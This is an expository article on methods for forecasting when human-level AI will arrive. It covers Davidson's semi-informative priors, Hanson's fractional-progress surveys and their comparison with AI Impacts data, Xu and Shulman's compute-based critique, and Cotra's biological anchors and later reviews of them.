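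The starting date of 1956 could be challenged as too early or too late. Serious attempts arguably became possible only around 2000, when a billion-dollar budget could first buy a computer with about the power of a human brain. One could also argue that the count should begin in ancient times, because people have always tried to automate their work.

At *p* = 1/300, the start date makes little difference within the modern period. The chance by 2036 is 4.8% with a start in 2000, 4.2% with 1956 and 4.1% with 1945, when the first digital computer appeared. Starting in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.2%, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in 2020. When Davidson weights each year by how much technology advanced in it, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 139 modern years, and the chance rises to 3.1%. Weighting by population or economic growth gives similar results.

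The start date matters more when the first-trial probability is higher, because each failure then lowers the estimate more. At *p* = 1/100, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 excludes the earlier failures and raises the chance from 8.9% to 12%.

### Mixing models and allowing for impossibility

Since he can't tell which model is right, Davidson gives weight to several and adjusts the weights according to how well each one fits the failures so far. Suppose someone in 1956 had given equal weight to *p* = 1/10 and *p* = 1/100. The chance of getting through 64 years without AGI was only 12% under the first model and 61% under the second. By the end of 2020, the first model's weight should have fallen from 50% to 17%. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 10%, compared with 13% if the weights had stayed fixed.

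Davidson handles the possibility that AGI is impossible in the same way, as one more model, under which every attempt was certain to fail. If someone starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and believes *p* = 1/100 if it is possible, the chance of impossibility rises to 29% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. If the same person instead believes *p* = 1/10 if AGI is possible, the chance of impossibility rises to 67%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.9%. The higher *p* gives a slightly lower chance of AGI because the more someone expected early success, the more the long run of failures suggests that AGI is impossible. Davidson takes this as a reason not to start with a high *p*.

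His final central estimate is about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. It gives 30% initial weight each to trials measured in years, researcher-years and compute, and 10% to impossibility. His low estimate, 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, uses *p* = 1/1000, leaves out compute and gives impossibility 20%. His high estimate, 18% by 2036 and 35% by 2100, uses *p* = 1/100 and mostly starts counting in 2000. He chose all of these weights by intuition.

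The central forecast rises by eight percentage points in the first 16 years and by only another 12 in the following 64. This is partly because Davidson assumes that, after 2036, growth in the number of AI researchers slows to 4% a year and spending on the largest training runs stops growing. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the forecast passes 10% in about 2044 and doesn't reach 50% this century. A commenter in the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls that the forecast implied significantly longer timelines than the same funder's biological-anchors report, whose median was about 30 years.

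### Objections to the method

Many of the difficulties come from treating research as a series of independent draws. In the basic model, AGI is most likely to arrive in the first year, so it was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970. That is implausible if AGI takes many steps that build on one another. Davidson responds with a version in which AGI consists of several achievements, such as automating driving, teaching and consulting, and arrives only when the last of them does. The chance of AGI arriving in a given year then starts near zero, rises for a few decades and slowly declines. If he keeps the chance of success within the first 100 years at 25%, splitting AGI into two achievements raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, because less of the probability falls in the early years.

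That result depends on not knowing how many achievements remain. Suppose researchers have been working on each one since 1956, and each has Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2. If one is still missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. If three are missing, it is 0.8%, even if researchers have already completed a thousand others, because the model treats the achievements as unrelated. Davidson admits that this is unrealistic, since whatever solves one problem in AI often helps with another. Still, the example shows how much knowing what AI can and cannot yet do can change a forecast.

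Human-level AI also probably isn't a single event. Abilities improve gradually and at different speeds, but the method counts a system that can do 95% of cognitive work as a failure, just like one that can do 5%. One can reply that any gradual process passes a given threshold at some point, and that the method only requires a yes or no each year. But the result then depends on the threshold, and Davidson concedes that his inputs are too rough to respond to small changes in it. Someone who moved the threshold from "any human" to "most professionals" would probably still choose *p* = 1/300. And someone who thinks existing systems already meet a looser definition can't count 2026 as a failure.

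The choice of "first trial" is arbitrary under Laplace's rule, which gives different results for months and years because it assigns a probability of 1/2 to the first trial, however long it is. Davidson avoids this by choosing the first-trial probability, *p*, to match a judgment about a longer period. Suppose the chance of AGI in the first 20 years was 10%. With yearly trials, *p* must be 1/181, and with monthly trials, 1/2161. Either way, the chance by 2036 comes to 6.2%, though the 10% is still arbitrary.

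The same reasoning might seem to imply a respectable chance of turning lead into gold. Davidson replies that alchemy would get different inputs, with an earlier start date, a much higher chance of being impossible and hardly any researchers now working on it. This reply is reasonable, but it shows that the results are sensible mainly because of the inputs. He largely agrees, and estimates that replacing the whole mathematical framework while keeping the same judgments would change the answer by less than a factor of two.

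Those judgments are hard to keep track of. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasts ideal math papers, which set out their assumptions in the introduction, with papers that scatter them and force the reader to dig. To find out where the 8% comes from, a reader has to follow the first-trial probability, the growth forecasts, the start dates and the weights through separate parts of a very long report.

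The most serious limitation is that the method deliberately ignores partial progress. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received one message a year, stating how much research and compute had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. That person would know nothing about chess programs, image recognition or chatbots. A year in which AI learned to write software would lower their estimate as much as a year in which it learned nothing, because the message in both cases would be "not yet".

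In 2021, Davidson expected this omission to make his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were visibly far from AGI. He suggested that anyone who could rule out AGI in the next few years should count those years as failures in advance. Ruling out AGI through 2025 lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

### Using the method in 2026

Now that 2025 has passed, the central model gives a figure close to that 4.6% by default. The figure still works as a starting point because it shows how far the evidence from the AI systems of 2026 has to shift the estimate, but it would be a strange final forecast for anyone who has used those systems.

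Suppose someone starts from a 4.6% chance of AGI by 2036, or odds of about 1 to 21, and now believes the chance is 50%. That person must think the progress seen so far is about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. If the progress is only five times as likely, the forecast should be about 19%. Two people who disagree about timelines can use this calculation to find out whether they disagree about the starting point or about how much recent progress should change it.

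But the evidence has to be something the model doesn't already include. The model already accounts for growth in researchers and compute, which raises its central estimate from 4% to 8%. Someone who starts from Davidson's mixed forecast and raises it because companies are spending so much on training would be counting that spending twice. The model doesn't include what AI systems can do, so evidence about their capabilities can justify raising or lowering the forecast.

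The method also helps show that seventy years of failure don't by themselves mean the next ten will bring failure too. With yearly trials starting in 1956, a forecaster at the end of 2026 can put the chance of AGI in the next decade below 1% only by choosing a first-trial probability below about 1/920. That is equivalent to believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take more than nine centuries, and Davidson's reference classes give little support for so much confidence.

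The method is unsuited to predicting a more precise date, because it spreads probability thinly over centuries and cannot represent a belief that AGI will probably arrive in, say, the 2050s. Davidson says that when people can measure what fraction of the necessary progress they have made, and how fast they are making it, they should usually extrapolate from that instead. His example is the number of transistors on a chip, which rose steadily enough for engineers to predict when it would pass a given level. Progress toward human-level AI has no agreed measure of that kind, so a forecaster who wants to extrapolate must first find a way to estimate how much of it has been made.

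## Asking researchers how far their fields have come

Robin Hanson sought estimates of AI progress from people who had watched a field long enough to judge its pace. Before becoming an economist, he did AI research from 1985 to 1993, some of it on methods that use probability. In 2012 he went back to a conference on those methods. He estimated in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) that the field had come 5–10% of the way from where it stood twenty years earlier to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

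A *fractional-progress estimate* is a judgment like this one, of what share of the distance to human level a field has covered in a stated period. Hanson collected more of them until 2017, mostly from researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events. He looked for people who had worked in a subfield of AI for at least twenty years, and asked them what share of the distance the subfield had covered in that time and whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

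### From a percentage to a date

Hanson extrapolated these answers at a constant rate. If a field has come 5% of the way in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 years, of which 380 remain. At 10%, it takes 200 years, of which 180 remain. Hanson called this an outside view and concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

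When the percentages are small, a slight change in an expert's answer changes the forecast greatly. Answering 1% instead of 2% adds a thousand years, while answering 40% instead of 41% adds about one year. Most of the answers Hanson received were 10% or lower, and it is hard to believe that anyone can reliably tell whether a field is 5% or 10% of the way to human-level AI when nobody has built it.

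The answers also depend on the period chosen. Hanson thought that progress in his own field had arguably slowed over thirty years, because a 1988 book by Judea Pearl, a pioneer of probabilistic reasoning, had been such a big advance. A twenty-year period ending in 2012 leaves that book out.

Hanson later added a rule that respondents should judge a field as people understood it twenty years earlier. Otherwise researchers could redefine their field around whatever had worked. For example, if translation researchers gave up on novels and came to think of their subject as translating technical manuals, they could report excellent progress without getting much closer to what a human translator does.

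### What the researchers answered

The table combines Hanson's notes with the calculation above. The years left run from the date of each answer.

| Subfield | Respondent | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-understandable explanation | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 | Not recorded |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
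| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Not recorded |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 | None |
| Early visual processing in humans | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | 380 | Slower |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | 380 | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| No particular subfield | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | 380 | Not recorded |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 380 | Faster in the last five years |
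| Probabilistic AI | Hanson and a few others, 2012 | 5–10% | 180–380 | None |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 | None |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | 180 | Slower |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 | Faster in the last five years |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 | Not recorded |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013; Kautz, 2016 | Already at or past human level 20 years earlier | 0 | Not recorded |

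Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, such as a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. Computers have long been better at it than people. But Rossi, who specializes in the closely related subject of constraint reasoning, said that her field had come 10% of the way. She may have been thinking of everything people do when they reason about constraints, including working out what the constraints are, while Faltings and Kautz may have meant only the solving. It isn't clear from Hanson's notes. Their answers imply waits of 180 years for constraint reasoning and zero for constraint satisfaction.

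Peter Norvig, a well-known AI researcher, described progress to Hanson task by task, so his answer can't be reduced to one number. He said speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. He also said search engines had far surpassed people at finding relevant pages and did fairly well at leaving out irrelevant ones, but deeper question answering still had far to go.

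Everyone Hanson asked in 2012 reported a steady pace, and the four people who reported acceleration all answered between 2014 and 2016. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists all four in its table, although an early summary there still mentions only one. Three of the four dated the acceleration to the last few years, which matters because the forecast uses the average pace over the whole twenty years. If half of the ten percentage points that Kautz reported for language came in the last five years, the recent pace would be one point a year, and the wait would be 90 years instead of 180.

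### A larger survey with much shorter forecasts

AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in 2016, as part of the survey in which Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI. Each respondent named the area they had worked in longest, said how long they had worked there, and estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered since they started. For example, an estimate of 20% in six years implies a total of 30 years at the same pace, with 24 remaining in 2016 and 20 in 2020.

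AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares these answers with Hanson's, counting from 2020 in both cases.

| Respondents | Number | Median years left from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
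| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

The median of 372 years corresponds to an answer of 5% in 2012, which implies 380 years from 2012, or 372 from 2020. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field than in the first. Among the nine people in Hanson's sample whose views on this are known, four (44%) saw acceleration, three saw no change and two saw a slowdown.

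A year before the larger survey, Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, asked why Hanson's respondents seemed so much more pessimistic than researchers who named a date for human-level AI. One possible reason she gave was that asking for a date encourages people to take the inside view, which makes them over-optimistic, while asking about past progress corrects for this. If this were the main reason, the 2016 researchers should also have seemed far more pessimistic when asked about past progress. But those answers implied a median date of 2056, the same year as their median answer when AI Impacts asked how long it would be until HLMI was 50% likely. (Other wordings produced less consistent dates.) So most of the gap probably came from Hanson's choice of respondents rather than his question.

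### Why the samples disagree

In February 2020, Hanson offered AI Impacts an explanation for the gap. He had limited his sample to people with at least twenty years in a field, and he suggested that AI Impacts do the same. Applying that limit raised the 2016 median from 36 years to 142, but this was still less than half of Hanson's median, and only eight people were left in the sample.

AI Impacts gives two possible reasons why experienced researchers' estimates imply longer waits. Most progress may have happened recently, so veterans average it with many slow years. Or newer researchers may overestimate the significance of the progress they have seen.

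A third possibility is that people tend to say "ten or fifteen percent" however long they have been in a field. The method would then produce short forecasts from newcomers and long ones from veterans, even in a field whose pace never changes. For someone with exactly 20 years in a field, a wait of 142 years from 2020 corresponds to an answer of about 12%. For someone with five years, a wait of 24 years corresponds to about 15%. These percentages are nearly the same, and the forecasts differ so much mainly because the method divides one by 20 years of work and the other by five.

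Acceleration could produce the same pattern, but it would have to be extreme. Suppose a field covered 12% of the distance in 20 years, all of it in the last five. A researcher who arrived five years ago should then also say 12%, which gives a wait of about 33 years from 2020, still longer than the newcomers' median of 24. This test is imprecise, because there were only eight veterans and the newcomers may have had more or less than five years' experience, but it suggests that a real change of pace explains only part of the difference.

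People also tend to leave a subfield once its main problems are solved, so those still there after twenty years are more likely to be working on hard problems. Newcomers crowd into fast-moving subfields, which in 2016 meant machine learning. The survey reached only machine-learning researchers, so it had nobody from analogical reasoning or knowledge representation, both of which Hanson had included. AI Impacts warns that human-level ability may require parts of AI outside machine learning.

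Even within the 2016 survey, the choice of subfield made some difference. Respondents who named a broad area, such as machine learning as a whole, had a median of 32 years from 2020. Those who named a narrower one, such as robotics, had a median of 44. This is odd, because machine learning as a whole can hardly reach human level before its parts do. (AI Impacts counts 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones, more than the 107 responses it used, so at least one of those numbers is probably wrong.)

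Hanson's sample is also tiny and consists of people he happened to meet. In 2016 Open Philanthropy listed it among surveys whose participants were not chosen by an objective criterion. Grace noted that his method was conversational and that the answers agreed with his own views. He might have prompted the people he asked to agree with him, or at least to answer modestly, since several had just spoken at the same event or listened to him speak. The answers may still be right, but 15 such conversations are not enough to support a forecast of nearly four centuries against 107 survey responses that imply a few decades.

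### What "distance" means

Neither survey told respondents how to measure progress. A respondent who says "5%" has to imagine both the remaining problems and a scale for adding them up, and different scales can give very different forecasts from the same history.

Grace suggested that researchers might measure how far their field has come on one scale and its pace on another. Suppose a field is at 10% of human level and its performance has doubled every five years for the last twenty. Its researchers would say that it had come a little over 9% of the way in those twenty years. They might also report no acceleration, because the doubling time had not changed. With these two answers, Hanson's method would give a forecast of about 190 years to human level, but if the doublings continued, the field would get there in about 17.

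The growth of computing power is one reason to expect progress of this shape, since a constant rate per year ignores how much faster the inputs to research have been growing. But respondents may not have thought in doublings. Someone who divided the work into a hundred roughly equal problems and had seen five of them solved would have used the scale that Hanson's method requires.

AI Impacts also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If AI must instead match people at nearly all cognitive work, as in the usual definition, most of the slower subfields must reach that level too, and Hanson's sample implies a wait of thousands of years. Grace wondered whether researchers instead expected a few fast-growing subfields to produce AI with the full range of human skills. If that happened, the pace of the other subfields would hardly matter.

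### How the estimates held up

Most of these answers are more than a decade old, so we can compare the extrapolations with what happened, though only roughly. About ten years after the survey began, one critic went through its oldest entries in an online discussion and argued that the method had made terrible predictions across the board.

Language is the clearest case. The field would have moved from 20% of the way in 2013 to 33% in 2026 at Cardie's pace of one percentage point a year, or from 10% in 2016 to 15% in 2026 at Kautz's. The critic struggled to name a language task on which models still performed below human level, because people had started using language to pose other kinds of problems. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) that AI as a whole had already reached human level. Even someone who rejects that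 claim could find 15% or 33% absurdly low for language. Deeper question answering, which Norvig had named as an exception, is now an ordinary use of chatbots.

Mitchell had given 5% for analogical reasoning. She is known for work on letter-string puzzles, in which a solver sees one string change into another and has to change a third in the same way. The critic gave ten of these to one of OpenAI's language models, and it got nine right. When asked what *z* should become if *a* becomes *ab*, it answered *zb*, but the puzzle's author presumably wanted *zy*. Ten puzzles are a small test, the model may have seen similar ones in its training data, and analogy involves more than letter strings. Still, someone who expected another 5% in twenty years would not have predicted nine out of ten by the early 2020s.

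The survey's only entry on vision is hard to score. Meese studied how humans process what they see, so his 5% may describe how well scientists understand human vision rather than how well machines can see. A better comparison is the demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference, a system that wrote sentences describing short videos of simple events. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and only 7.9% as describing a salient event in the video. Hanson called this impressive given the difficulty of the problem, but thought there was still a long way to go. Commercial AI models now routinely summarize video clips as a minor feature, without a separate system built for the task.

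Robotics supports Hanson better, since it has remained further from human level than language has. Even so, the critic thought it would be hard to argue that robotic grasping had covered less than another 10% of the distance in ten years, and that in simulation it might be roughly at human level. Even 10% would be more than twenty times Dollar's pace, but the critic admitted that the progress was difficult to measure, and success in simulation does not guarantee that a real robotic hand can hold a wet glass. Robotics is also weak evidence about human-level AI in the sense of cognitive work.

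There may be no fair way to test some of the other answers. The critic skipped knowledge representation because it was unclear what human level would mean there. In the early 1990s, researchers in that field mostly designed formal languages in which people could write down facts for a computer to reason with. Language models answer many questions that require such facts, but they learn them from text. Under Hanson's rule, which considers the field as people conceived of it in 1992, it is unclear whether this counts as enormous progress on the task or very little progress on the research program. Husfeldt's estimate of under 0.5% for human-understandable explanation is similarly hard to test. AI systems now explain things fluently, but he may have meant a faithful account of how a system reached its own answer, which requires more than fluency.

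These checks are one critic's judgment in hindsight, and the critic had not worked in each subfield for twenty years. The fair way to update the survey would be to ask the same researchers again, and the critic expected them to give much higher percentages now. If a language researcher said in 2026 that the field had come 80% of the way in twenty years, the implied wait would be five years, compared with the 180 years implied by Kautz's answer in 2016. A change that large within ten years would mean that the method was wrong to assume a constant pace for that field.

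### Hanson's defense and his later forecasts

Hanson still held his long forecast in 2019, when AI Impacts interviewed him. Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, afterwards contrasted his estimate of a century or more with the roughly 50 years that AI researchers gave.

Hanson's most specific later statement is in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a magazine feature that asked six people for the year by which they were 50% confident that a machine would match or exceed most humans in every intellectual domain. He answered "roughly 2150". He said his uncertainty was wide, but he was "pretty sure" that it would not happen in the next thirty years and offered to bet on it. The feature is undated, but he refers to the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the systems then in the news, so he probably wrote it in 2022 or 2023.

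A date of 2150 is about 240 years earlier than the 2392 that AI Impacts calculated from his survey. It is close to the 2162 implied by the answers of the eight veterans in the 2016 survey, though he doesn't say that he used them. He also thought the first human-level AI was slightly more likely to be a brain emulation (a computer model that reproduces the workings of a human brain) than a system based on language models. His survey didn't cover progress toward emulation, so his forecast must also rest on something else.

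In the feature, he argues from his own experience and from a measure of economic value. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about new AI demonstrations, concluded that human-level AI must be near, and left for Silicon Valley to work on it. He repeats his point about earlier booms and adds that people are bad at judging how far away human-level AI is because their own minds feel simpler than they are. He prefers to look at what the world pays for. It pays far more for human workers than for machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI, whose share had been rising very slowly.

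Earlier booms are a fair argument for averaging over a long period. If bursts of progress come and go, twenty years of work will include slow stretches as well as fast ones, and a newcomer who has only seen a burst will expect too much. On this view, the acceleration that respondents reported after 2014 should eventually fade, as earlier ones did. But Hanson's warning about judging distances applies to his own respondents too. They could remember past progress, but to turn it into a percentage they also had to judge how much remained, which he says people get wrong. If minds contain more hidden complexity than introspection reveals, even 5% may have been too high. The record in language suggests instead that the respondents' estimates were too low.

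His statements since then are less exact. Liron Shapira, who debated him about the risks of AI in July 2024, understood him to believe that AI was "50+ years" from human intelligence, in a discussion of *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. This second-hand account is compatible with 2150. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, probably from 2025, Hanson predicts that AI will take decades to have a large economic impact. (The first "GPT" in the title stands for "general-purpose technology".) He expects the current boom to end in a bust like those after 1929, 1973 and 2000, and thinks a falling population might pause innovation before transformative AI arrives. He gives no new date for human-level AI. He also says he is following the technology less closely than he did in the 1980s boom, and that he doesn't need the details to see the big picture.

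## Measuring progress by resources spent instead of years passed

Hanson extrapolated from 5–10% in twenty years to a wait of centuries, on the condition that AI continued "at current rates of progress". Researchers had achieved those rates while their computers became about a thousand times more powerful. Mark Xu and Carl Shulman, who study the risks of advanced AI, argue that extending the rate for centuries assumes computing power will keep growing equally fast for centuries. They calculated how much computing power that growth would produce and concluded that the forecast can't be right.

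### What 372 more years of the same growth would mean

If computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years, it grows roughly 10<sup>56</sup>-fold over the 372 years that AI Impacts derived from Hanson's survey. Those 372 years contain 18.6 periods of twenty years, and 1000<sup>18.6</sup> is about 10<sup>56</sup>.

Xu and Shulman more carefully estimate how much compute the largest training run could use after another 372 years. World output has historically grown by about 3.5% a year. If the largest run keeps the same share of the economy, its budget would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>5</sup> over that time. The price of computation has fallen tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years it would fall tenfold 48 times, so each dollar would buy 10<sup>48</sup> times as many operations. A single run could therefore use 10<sup>53</sup> times as much compute. GPT-3, which they took as the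 frontier, needed about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, so the largest run in the 2390s would use about 10<sup>76</sup>. They left out the rising share of the economy that goes to AI, which would have made the estimate larger.

This is far more computation than evolution used to produce human intelligence. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. She assumed 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of evolution, with 10<sup>21</sup> creatures alive at any time, each doing as much computation as a nematode worm (about 10<sup>4</sup> operations a second). That makes 10<sup>41</sup> operations. The extrapolation therefore implies that researchers will need 10<sup>35</sup> times as much computation as evolution used, even though evolution had no engineers and no plan.

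Evolution on Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky to produce intelligence. People can only ask how hard intelligence is to evolve on a planet where it did evolve, however unlikely that was. Xu and Shulman doubt that luck has made intelligence look much easier to evolve than it is, partly because similar abilities have evolved independently in different lineages.

The total also exceeds what physics seems to allow. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates from this limit that conventional computing could reach at most about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. All the sunlight that has ever struck Earth amounts to roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>34</sup> joules, enough for fewer than 10<sup>54</sup> operations. A run of 10<sup>76</sup> operations would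 need more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as much energy.

Forethought also estimates that chips could become about 6.5 factors of ten more efficient. Chip production could grow by another five factors of ten on Earth's energy, and by nine more if people captured all the energy the sun emits. Together, these gains make about 20 factors of ten, far short of 53. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow more growth if anyone can make it work.

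The same calculation is less damaging to the shorter forecasts. For the eight veterans in the 2016 survey, whose answers implied 142 years, Xu and Shulman get 10<sup>43</sup> operations, a hundred times the estimate for evolution. They call this arguable but still extremely high. Even the forecasts of three or four decades assume growth that could not last. Companies had recently been multiplying the compute in their largest runs by ten every year, and thirty years at that pace would multiply it by 10<sup>30</sup>.

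### Why the choice of scale decides the forecast

Xu and Shulman use a savings account to explain the mistake of measuring progress by years passed. A deposit of $1 at 10% annual interest takes about 241 years to grow to $10 billion. After 24 years, a tenth of the time has passed, but the account holds only about $10. It doesn't reach $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, until about year 217.

If a saver measures progress in dollars, a tenth of the way to $10 billion is $1 billion, which takes 217 years to reach. The other $9 billion takes only 24 more years, but a saver who expected it to come at the same average pace would predict a total of 2,174 years, nine times the actual time. If the saver measures progress in factors of ten, a tenth of the way is $10, which takes 24 years, and multiplying that by ten gives the right total. This second measure is a log scale, on which going from $1 to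 $10 is as much progress as going from $1 billion to $10 billion.

A log scale doesn't by itself shorten Hanson's forecast. If computing power grows by a constant percentage each year and every tenfold increase brings equal progress, then progress per year is constant and the forecast stays the same. But measuring the distance in factors of ten gives a total of 10<sup>53</sup>, which is not believable. Xu and Shulman conclude that the researchers' percentages can't have measured equal steps on a log scale.

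Suppose instead that a field needed 15 orders of magnitude more compute than it had in 1992. By 2012 it had gained three, a fifth of the total, but its systems might still have been so weak that researchers estimated it had come only 5% of the way. The remaining 12 would take 80 years at the old pace, or 17 years if compute began growing fivefold every year.

Evolution gives one reason to think that people underrate early progress. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans, and after more than 90% of the growth in brain size. Yet few people would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was 90% of the way to human level. If people judge AI the same way, their estimates of the percentage completed will stay low until AI is close to human level, then rise quickly.

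### Whether compute is the right thing to count

Progress might be limited by researchers' ideas rather than compute, so that nobody would know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computers. But research effort has been growing too. At the 11% a year that Davidson assumed for AI, 372 years of growth would multiply the number of researchers by about 10<sup>17</sup>. Even starting from one person, the field would end up with about nine million researchers for every person alive today.

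This argument is less conclusive against the critic than the compute calculation is against Hanson's date, because we can use evolution to get an upper estimate of the computation needed but have no similar estimate for the ideas needed. Someone could consistently believe that human-level AI takes more ideas than people will ever have. But that claim is much stronger than Hanson's, and it fits poorly with how much AI has improved since 2020 from larger training runs.

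Hanson sometimes measures progress by economic growth instead of years. In one post, he converted three centuries of progress into twenty doublings of the world economy, at fifteen years each. He wrote that if brain emulations arrived halfway through and made the economy double every month, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. By this measure, human-level AI requires a certain amount of growth, and its arrival date depends on how fast the economy grows.

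The objection is weaker against this version of his estimate. Twenty doublings would make the economy about a million times larger, which is enormous but not absurd in the way that 10<sup>76</sup> operations is. This version still gives a distant date as long as the economy keeps growing slowly. But it requires some reason why AI should advance in step with world output instead of with the resources spent on AI, which have grown far faster. Hanson has also suggested that better hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms, because it lets researchers test ideas that were previously too expensive to try. If so, compute is the more natural measure of progress, and the original objection applies again.

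### How fast the inputs have grown

Computing power grew about a thousandfold between 1992 and 2012, or about 1.4x a year, which is slow by recent standards. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a few thousand times as many as GPT-3.

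Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. The cost of training has grown 3.5x a year, while the computing performance a dollar buys has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x a year, which roughly matches the growth in compute. Companies have bought more and better chips and run them for longer.

The number of researchers can't grow nearly this fast. At Davidson's 11% a year, it doubles about every six and a half years, and in that time compute growing at 5x a year increases roughly 40,000-fold. Forecasters who expect progress to follow the number of researchers should therefore expect a much smaller speed-up than those who expect it to follow compute.

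### Cotra's attempt to measure the distance

To predict a date from the growth of compute, a forecaster also needs to know how much compute is required. Cotra used biological anchors to try to estimate this for transformative AI, assuming the methods of 2020. There are several ways to count the computation that "trained" the human brain, so she made six estimates, or anchors. Epoch AI summarizes the results.

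| Anchor | What Cotra took from biology | Median operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's processing power, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
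| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, and as many adjustable parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six are much too low.

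The horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, whereas one that runs a company might need years. For the middle four anchors, the compute required is

operations per second of experience × seconds per horizon × number of horizons

For the genome anchor, Cotra assumed that the model runs at 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, ten times her estimate for the brain, and has a horizon of about five years, or 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds. The genome contains 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> bytes, which is used as the number of parameters. If the model needs about one horizon of experience for each parameter, training takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations, close to the median in the table.

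The lifetime anchor is simpler. A brain doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds does 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold because existing models needed far more data than a person does and because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She then raised it again because companies could already afford training runs near the low end of the estimate but hadn't produced anything transformative.

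To turn these requirements into dates, she assumed that after 2025 spending on the largest run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better methods to halve the compute required every two to three years. This gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040, according to Epoch AI.

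### What has happened to her forecast

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast. He thinks she was right that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs and that effective compute would be a good measure of this. But he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible, because he thinks her growth rates were too low. He relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, which compared the inputs to Cotra's model and a later version by Davidson with Epoch AI's data and projections. Effective compute grew by 3.6x a year in the models, while Crox's figure was 10.7x, combining 3.6x from compute and 3x from better algorithms.

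About three quarters of the error, on a log scale, came from Cotra's assumption that algorithms would improve only about 1.3x a year. She had warned that she spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she put most of her effort into the distribution of compute requirements, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

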